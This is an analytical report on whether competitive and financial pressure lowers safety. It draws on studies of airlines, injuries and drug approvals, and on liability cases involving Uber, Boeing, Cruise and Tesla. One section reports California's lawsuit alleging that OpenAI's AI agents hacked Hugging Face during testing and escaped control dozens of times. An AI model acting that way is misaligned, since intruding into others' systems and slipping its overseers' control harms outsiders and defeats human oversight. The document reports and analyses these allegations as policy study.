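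| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in the main regressions.

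They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that participants tended to match their opponents. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. When they allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant.

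The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of playing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out the participant's first-round choice. After participants had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position had the same effect in every situation, found no clear effect of falling behind.

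The three groups also took part at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and their demographics differed. About 69% of the participants in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The stakes were a few pounds, the setbacks hurt nobody else, and the participants did not run AI companies.

The experiment used the same speed advantage as the example from Han and colleagues, whose thresholds of 33% and 78% put the 10%, 60% and 90% groups in different zones. Their theory predicts mostly Unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and a switch to Safe at 90%. Participants at 90% did not make that switch and were much more reckless than predicted, while those at 60% were safer than predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the rough pattern with a similar model, but the version that fit best had players who hardly responded to their earnings.

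The tendency to match an opponent fits the theory better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back because it expects its rival to respond if it speeds up, and people who answer Unsafe with Unsafe pose that threat. The same habit can keep a race going once it has started. Under the model's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind also races until it catches up, which matches the experiment's title but is only weakly supported by its data.

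Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds. Measuring that would require some participants to develop the same technology alone, with the same risks and prize.

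## Whether financial pressure reduces safety in other industries

Uber and Boeing were both under commercial pressure, but the details are public mainly because people died. A congressional committee is unlikely to demand the records of a manufacturer whose aircraft have not crashed, so nobody knows how many other companies took similar shortcuts without a fatal accident.

Suppose 100 companies each launch a new machine, 80 of them under heavy cost pressure, and 10% of each group have a serious accident. Investigators would find cost pressure at eight of the ten companies that had accidents, even though it made no difference. If pressure doubled the risk, they would find it at 16 of 18, or 89%. Someone who read only accident reports would struggle to tell these two cases apart, because that requires data on the companies that had no accident.

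### What a fair comparison needs

A better study needs a measure of pressure, a measure of safety and a comparison group of similar companies under less pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, described the ideal experiment as giving extra money to one of two identical firms, chosen at random, and seeing whether its injury rate falls.

Researchers cannot randomly assign financial pressure to firms, so they compare firms that also differ in other ways. Heavy machinery injures people but is also good security for a loan, so firms with a lot of it may have more debt and more injuries even if debt does not make them less safe. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety. Accidents are expensive, so weak finances can also be the result of poor safety. These problems can make financial pressure look more harmful than it is. Spending heavily on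 safety can have the opposite effect, because it leaves a safe firm with less cash.

### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose used each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) from the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the profit figure. She also controlled for differences in flight length, experience and routes.

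An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Airlines with managers who were consistently good at both profit and safety are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though managers who got better or worse at both over time still could.

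Accidents are rare, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Rose had about 1,000 accidents over 30 years, and her basic estimate was compatible with anything from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more. The link between finances and safety was strongest among the smaller airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA might watch them more closely.

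She also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Among small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but this is hard to interpret because a careful airline may report a larger share of its incidents.

In 1978 the United States let its airlines compete on price. Rose explained in a separate review that people worried the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old rules, under which they competed on service instead. Her accident data showed no increase in risk after deregulation. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always make an industry dangerous, although the FAA regulated safety throughout.

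But a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. Accident rates were falling by about 7% a year, so by Rose's estimate, a 7.6-point drop in every airline's margin would have offset only about one year of that decline.

A later study by Madsen fits less well with the idea that poorer airlines are more dangerous. It examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. A manager slightly short of a target can perhaps reach it by trimming maintenance or training, while one far short has less reason to try.

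### Earnings targets and injuries

Large American companies face a target of this kind every quarter, when financial analysts forecast their earnings. When eBay missed its forecast by one cent at the end of 2004, its share price dropped 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the rates as one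 worker in 24 compared with one in 27. At a factory with 1,000 workers, that difference would mean about five more injuries a year.

The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, which is evidence against the explanation that busy years simply raise both earnings and injuries.

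Caskey and Ozel's measure of pressure is weak because it shows only which firms landed just above the target, not how hard they tried to reach it. Some of the firms just above the target were probably lucky, and firms that missed by a cent may have tried just as hard.

The link between financial pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Financial pressure apparently harms safety less when others make injuries hard for managers to ignore.

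*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and discuss safety more when they present their results. Analysts choose which firms to follow, so this may be because they prefer well-run ones. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that attention from investors is always bad for safety.

### Debt and sudden changes in cash

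Cohn and Wardlaw studied whether workplace injuries rise when firms are short of money, using 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 American firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. A firm's future debt did not predict its present injuries, which suggests that the injuries were not causing the debt.

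Results for cash were less consistent. Firms with more of it had fewer injuries, but the difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that had changed some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let firms bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
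- Changes in the price of oil gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

In all three, firms that gained cash had fewer injuries than similar firms, or firms that lost cash had more. A typical difference in cash flow changed the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

All three studies have weaknesses. The firms hit hardest by the credit crisis were on a different trend before it began, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 firms. When workplaces were matched within the same industry, the tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of two models. But any explanation other than financial pressure would have to account for the same pattern in three groups of firms that had little else in common.

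Skipping safety work in this way may lose money even for the firm itself. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, with many assumptions, that each additional injury reduced a firm's value by about $99,000. A firm that is short of cash this year may still postpone a repair that would pay for itself within five years. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) similarly reports that safety got worse at firms that broke the terms of their loans, after creditors gained more control and pressed for savings.

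An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. Boeing's case makes the second point plausible, since two aircraft of a model that met the rules crashed.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The closest parallel to releasing a product too soon is drug approval under deadlines. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide on most new drugs within a fixed time, which is six months for urgent drugs, or risk losing fees that pay its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that among urgent drugs still waiting, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve one in the sixth month as in the fourth, a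 rush that had not existed before the deadlines.

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records also had errors. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

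The correction reduced the ratio from almost five to three. Those percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so by a rough calculation the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a serious new warning on the label and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

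An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and the results were in the same direction.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines drug approvals around informal deadlines, which have less to do with how difficult a drug is to review. Approvals surge at the end of the month, before holidays and especially in December, which accounts for about 20% of them, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Patients later suffered more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths from drugs approved during these surges. Drug companies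 might be hurrying their harder applications to finish before Christmas, but this seems a less likely explanation for the additional harm than tired officials rushing to finish pending reviews.

These studies measure the harm from hurrying but do not show that the deadlines were a mistake. Patients also got useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accepted that this benefit might outweigh the harm.

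### Races between scientists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition lowers quality in structural biology, where teams race to be first to work out a protein's shape. A public database scores how well each finished structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used a protein's known features to predict how many citations its structure would attract, and treated that prediction as a measure of how much scientists would want to solve it first.

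Teams finished the most promising structures more than two months sooner than the least promising ones, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A structure that far below average is worse than roughly three-quarters of the others.

Because important proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein also studied government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about being first. The drop in quality was smaller in these groups' work. In a separate survey experiment, scientists randomly assigned to imagine strong competition said they would work faster and make fewer checks. This is the closest evidence here to the ideal experiment, but it measures what people say they would do.

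Hill thinks scientists overestimate the damage from coming second. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," he told Kellogg Insight (2025). A firm may similarly overestimate the threat from its rivals.

Other teams later repaired most of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Unlike flawed vehicles, the structures put no passengers at risk before they were repaired. Firefox's move to faster releases suggests that hurrying does not always lower quality.

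### How far the findings carry over

| Source | Pressure | Difference in safety or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Profit margin 7.6 points lower | About 8% more accidents |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt higher by 22% of assets | 5.6% more injuries |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Typical fall in cash flow | 8% to 12% more injuries |
| Caskey and Ozel | Just meeting an earnings forecast | About 12% more injuries |
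| KFF Health News | Approval near a deadline | Serious problems in 15% of drugs, against 5% |
| Hill and Stein | Most promising proteins, against least | Quality 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The rows do not measure equal amounts of pressure, so any ranking of them is approximate. But the deadline effect is much larger than the effects of profit and debt. A plausible reason is that a shortage of money affects the whole company a little, while a deadline affects the decision to release, when someone could still ask for another test.

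The studies of airlines and workplaces are therefore most useful for fleets already in service. A robotaxi company short of cash will probably be somewhat slower to repair sensors or hire remote staff, particularly if it is small and nobody is checking. The figure of about 10% does not carry over, because it comes from mature industries where most injuries happen one at a time, whereas a fault in a software update reaches every car in the fleet at once.

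The drug studies are a better guide to the decision to launch, although they concern a regulator, which has no product to sell. They support the view that a fixed date makes a release riskier, but how much riskier is very uncertain.

Crash records will not soon show whether financial pressure makes autonomous cars less safe. Waymo's reported rate implies about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If half of those miles came from a period of financial strain, injury crashes would have to be about a third more frequent in that half for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 2.5 billion miles, or more than 12 years at Waymo's present pace, and its engineers would have changed the software many times by then.

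Researchers could learn more quickly by counting faults instead of injuries. Developers update their software often, so a regulator with the release dates could check whether updates released just before the end of a quarter or a promised launch needed more repairs afterwards. Cohen and colleagues did a similar check for drugs.

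## Who pays after an accident

In the stopping model, a firm tests longer if it expects to lose more after an accident. Liability law raises that loss, L, by making firms compensate the people they harm. If a firm always paid in full, L would equal the whole cost of the accident, and the firm would treat other people's losses as its own. In practice, L is usually smaller, sometimes much smaller.

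### Harm beyond a firm's assets

A court cannot make a firm pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, shows that a firm therefore takes too little care when an accident could cost more than its assets, because it has no financial reason to worry about the excess.

Suppose the driverless car firm has assets of $5 billion, and an accident would cause $20 billion of harm. It would bankrupt the firm and leave other people with the remaining $15 billion of losses. The firm therefore tests for 33 months instead of 47, and it would do the same if the harm were $50 billion. It also has no reason to buy a safety feature that would reduce the harm from $20 billion to $6 billion, although the feature would save other people $14 billion.

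Even $5 billion may be too high an estimate of L. Victims have to find out that the firm caused the harm and then prove it, which is difficult when most of the evidence is in the firm's software. Lawsuits also take years, and a payment in five years costs a firm less than the same payment today. Each row of the table adds a problem to the row above.

| What the firm expects | L | Firm stops after | Risk at release |
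|---|---|---|---|
| It will pay for all the harm | $20 billion | 47 months | 0.45% |
| It can lose only its assets | $5 billion | 33 months | 1.8% |
| Victims have a 50% chance of proving their case | $2.5 billion | 26 months | 3.6% |
| It will pay five years after the accident | $1.4 billion | 20 months | 6.6% |

Courts can correct for weak detection by raising damages. If a firm pays for only half the harm it does, doubling the damages restores its incentive to prevent harm, as Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998). But raising damages does not work on a firm that already stands to lose everything it owns.

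Insurance can make the problem better or worse, depending on how well the insurer can judge the car's risk. Suppose the law requires the firm to buy insurance for the full $20 billion. If the insurer can judge the risk, a fair premium would be about $364 million at a risk of 1.8% and $91 million at 0.45%, so the firm would gain by testing for the full 47 months. If the insurer cannot judge the risk and charges every firm the same premium, testing would not reduce the firm's accident costs, and in the model the firm would release the car on the first day. Real insurers are somewhere in between, because they know a lot about ordinary drivers but have little data on new autonomous systems.

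### Negligence and strict liability

A firm pays under a negligence rule only if it took less than reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

A negligence rule can partly solve Shavell's problem. If a court would regard 47 months of testing as reasonable, a firm that tests for that long owes nothing after an accident, so the last few months of testing remove all of its liability. With $8 billion in assets, the driverless car firm would test for 47 months under negligence but only 38 under strict liability. With $5 billion, it would stop at 33 months under either rule, because releasing early would be worth about $28 million more to it than testing for 47 months, even after expected damages.

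To find a firm negligent, a court has to know what care was reasonable, and the firm usually knows far more about its product than the judge does. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds followed federal guidance, so a jury might well have called it reasonable. Strict liability avoids this question. It also gives the firm a reason to consider how many cars to put on the road, since it pays even for accidents that careful testing does not prevent.

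### Who paid for the Tempe crash

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum less than two weeks after the crash. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

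In December 2020 Uber gave its self-driving unit and $400 million to a competitor, Aurora, in return for a 26% stake in the company. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in 2019, and press reports put its value in the sale at about $4 billion. The crash may have contributed to this drop, but the unit was also far behind Waymo and losing money, and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business.

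The settlement probably cost Uber less than the nine months its cars spent off public roads.

This outcome fits a pattern that Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, had already described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

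The Tempe case seems to fit. The NTSB had blamed both Uber and the operator, whom the company had left alone in the car, but prosecutors charged only the operator.

One reply is that she had more control than Elish's argument suggests. She was streaming television against Uber's rules and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. An operator who had simply been slow to react would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone.

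But her guilt does not determine what Uber should have paid. Punishing her may make other operators more careful, but it does not raise L for the company that decides how many operators to put in each car. She was also judgment proof in the ordinary sense, since hardly any individual could pay the damages for a death. Civil lawyers tend to pursue whoever has money, while prosecutors need a person or company that clearly broke a criminal law. This may explain why prosecutors charged the operator, while Uber paid the family.

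### What the 737 MAX cost Boeing

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. By that November, CNN had used Boeing's figures to calculate a total of about $20 billion, which included $8.6 billion in compensation to airlines but not the profit Boeing lost on cancelled orders.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and $243.6 million a criminal penalty. The penalty equalled what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

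A fine equal to the saving removes the profit from an offence only if the company is certain to be caught. If Boeing had expected a one in four chance of prosecution, the fine would have had to be four times as large to cancel the expected gain.

A door panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department replaced the plea with an agreement not to prosecute. Boeing promised another $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed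 the case that November at prosecutors' request, although he disagreed with them.

The two agreements therefore provided $944.5 million for families, or about $2.7 million for each of the 346 people who died. Most families also settled their own claims privately. Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in return the families who were suing gave up punitive damages, so juries had to decide only on compensation. The first jury awarded more than $28 million to one family in November 2025. In August 2026 another awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that the engineer's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court for the first time.

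If every family had received $29 million, the total would have been about $10 billion. The private settlements are confidential, but they were probably much smaller on average. Boeing's largest losses came from the grounding, which regulators ordered, not from lawsuits by the victims' families. A regulator that can take a product out of service may therefore raise L more than a court can.

Shareholders have had mixed results. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a decision that had let investors sue Boeing as a group for allegedly concealing safety problems with the MAX, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Boeing is also in arbitration over insurance coverage for the Ethiopian crash, seven years after it happened, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*.

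### Why a $20 billion loss did not deter Boeing

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Simulator-training costs avoided, by Boeing's assessment | $243.6 million |
| Two criminal penalties | $487.2 million |
| Money for families in the two agreements | $944.5 million |
| Direct cost of the grounding by late 2020 | About $20 billion |

Boeing lost about $20 billion, roughly 80 times what it had tried to save by avoiding the training, but the managers who made that choice did not expect such a loss. If they thought its chance was below 1.2%, avoiding the training would have looked profitable. The promise to airlines also attracted orders. If it won 200 extra sales at a profit of $12 million each, that threshold would have risen to about 13%.

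Boeing's safety analysis suggested a much lower chance of an accident, because Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time. A larger penalty would hardly have affected a manager who believed the analysis. The penalty might have given Boeing a stronger reason to check the assumption, but only if someone had suspected it was wrong and could get the question to the people negotiating with airlines.

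The loss also depended on events that were hard to foresee when Boeing made its promise to Southwest in 2011. American regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

Few of the people involved paid much themselves. Dennis Muilenburg left Boeing with about $62 million in pay and benefits, and later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the MAX, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. In August 2026 a court dismissed a similar suit against the directors and officers over the door panel, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

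The loss may still deter other companies. An aircraft manufacturer considering a similar promise today has a much better idea of what L could be, and so does its insurer.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise was penalized about $2.1 million after its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, less than the company's average daily loss in 2023. California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500, NHTSA $1.5 million and the Justice Department $500,000, all for incomplete or false reports about the crash rather than for the crash itself. Cruise also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in California.

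The largest verdict against Tesla concerns Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Autopilot bent down to find a phone he had dropped. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

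This case is awkward for Elish's argument. As in Tempe, a phone had distracted the nearest human, yet the jury held Tesla partly responsible as well. The punitive damages were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which makes up for some of the crashes that never reach a jury. Even so, the whole award equaled only about twelve days of Tesla's 2024 profit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

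On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. As in Tempe, the harm occurred before any product launch and affected an outsider who had not agreed to take part.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments, which is close to arguing that OpenAI's L is too low.

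California is suing OpenAI under two laws, one that forbids unfair business practices and one that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants restitution and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

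The penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, it would be $200,000 per defendant, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty, because it would apply before the next accident.

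OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. If other labs have the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it would also support the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

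Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of users' safety. The claims include negligence and strict liability, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

### Proposed liability rules for AI

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is to hold creators liable for what they build.

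Existing law has gaps, however. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage an AI agent does, or on how careful a developer has to be. An agent's behaviour depends on both the developer and the customer who instructs it, so each can blame the other. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if no person told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

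Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that civil courts could adapt long-standing principles of liability to new situations. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Members of Congress have proposed several rules, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026.

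| Proposal | Liability terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers pay for reckless design, users for reckless deployment | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies owe a duty of care; overrides state AI laws | Draft, September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers pay even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

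A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described it as a rule against recklessness, while Stanciuc later wrote that developers would have to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The standard of care matters because recklessness is usually harder to prove. The victim has to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

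*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the negotiators' draft, which includes a duty of care that resembles a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A victim would not have to show what testing a careful developer would have done, which is an advantage while experts disagree about what that testing should be.

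The SAFE AI Act combines liability with civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the Act's liability terms ambitious but noted that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

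Even strict liability runs into Shavell's problem if an AI system could do more harm than its developer is worth. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, while the developer can still pay. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the decisions behind the accident also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of that disaster.

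But nobody can measure a chance of one in 10,000, and a jury that guessed one in 1,000 would add $1 billion instead of $100 million. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so an appeals court might not uphold even the $100 million.

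## Who checks the firm's safety claims

Liability makes a firm pay after an accident. A regulator could stop an unsafe release beforehand, but only if it knew how unsafe the system was. The developer has most of the evidence about the system's safety and also gains the most from approval.

Suppose a regulator lets the driverless car firm launch once the risk of a serious accident is below 0.45%, which takes 47 months of testing. After 33 months, the firm knows the risk is still 1.8%. If it admits this, it has to test for 14 more months, at a cost of about $42 million, but if it reports 0.45%, it can launch at once. A firm that cared only about money would lie unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeded $42 million. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $420 million to deter it. By comparison, Cruise paid about $2.1 million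 for its incomplete and false reports.

Firms rarely need to lie, because they can omit information. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had found an MCAS failure "catastrophic". Internal warnings may also never reach anyone outside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

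### Four arrangements

Arrangements for checking a firm differ in who gathers the evidence, who can say no and who pays the checker.

| Arrangement | Gathers the evidence | Can say no | Pays the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-assessment | The developer | Nobody outside the developer | There is no checker |
| Delegated certification | The developer's employees, on the regulator's behalf | Those employees and the regulator | The developer pays its employees, the public pays the regulator |
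| Independent evaluation | An outside evaluator, using the developer's data | Usually only the developer | The developer or donors |
| Government licensing | Mostly the developer | The regulator | The public, or applicants through fees |

Delegated certification means that a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees do part of the approval work.

It matters who pays the people who check a firm's claims. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted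 less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone contributed.

### Cars

Before the Tempe crash, companies didn't have to apply to Arizona to test automated cars on its roads with an operator on board. Uber moved 16 cars there from San Francisco in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because Uber didn't have a $150 permit. Uber had argued that it didn't need the permit because a person was watching each car. The dispute wasn't about a test result, but a company with a bad test result could have left California just as easily.

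The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for a permit with a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate each application before granting the permit.

At the federal level, NHTSA asked developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on 12 subjects, from cybersecurity to what a car does after a crash. A developer could publish a vague one or none. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require these reports from anyone testing on public roads and to judge whether each company had adequate safeguards.

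NHTSA (2020) declined to adopt the recommendations. Acting administrator James Owens replied that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to transparency and safety. He promised to reconsider them once there was more agreement.

A regulator can notice that a company has no safety plan even though, as Owens rightly said, nobody could turn a safety report into a reliable estimate of risk. Uber had no safety manager, and a form requiring the manager's name would have exposed that problem.

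NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so a developer can launch a system despite a bad test result, and NHTSA may not find out. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and it can investigate and order a recall after launch.

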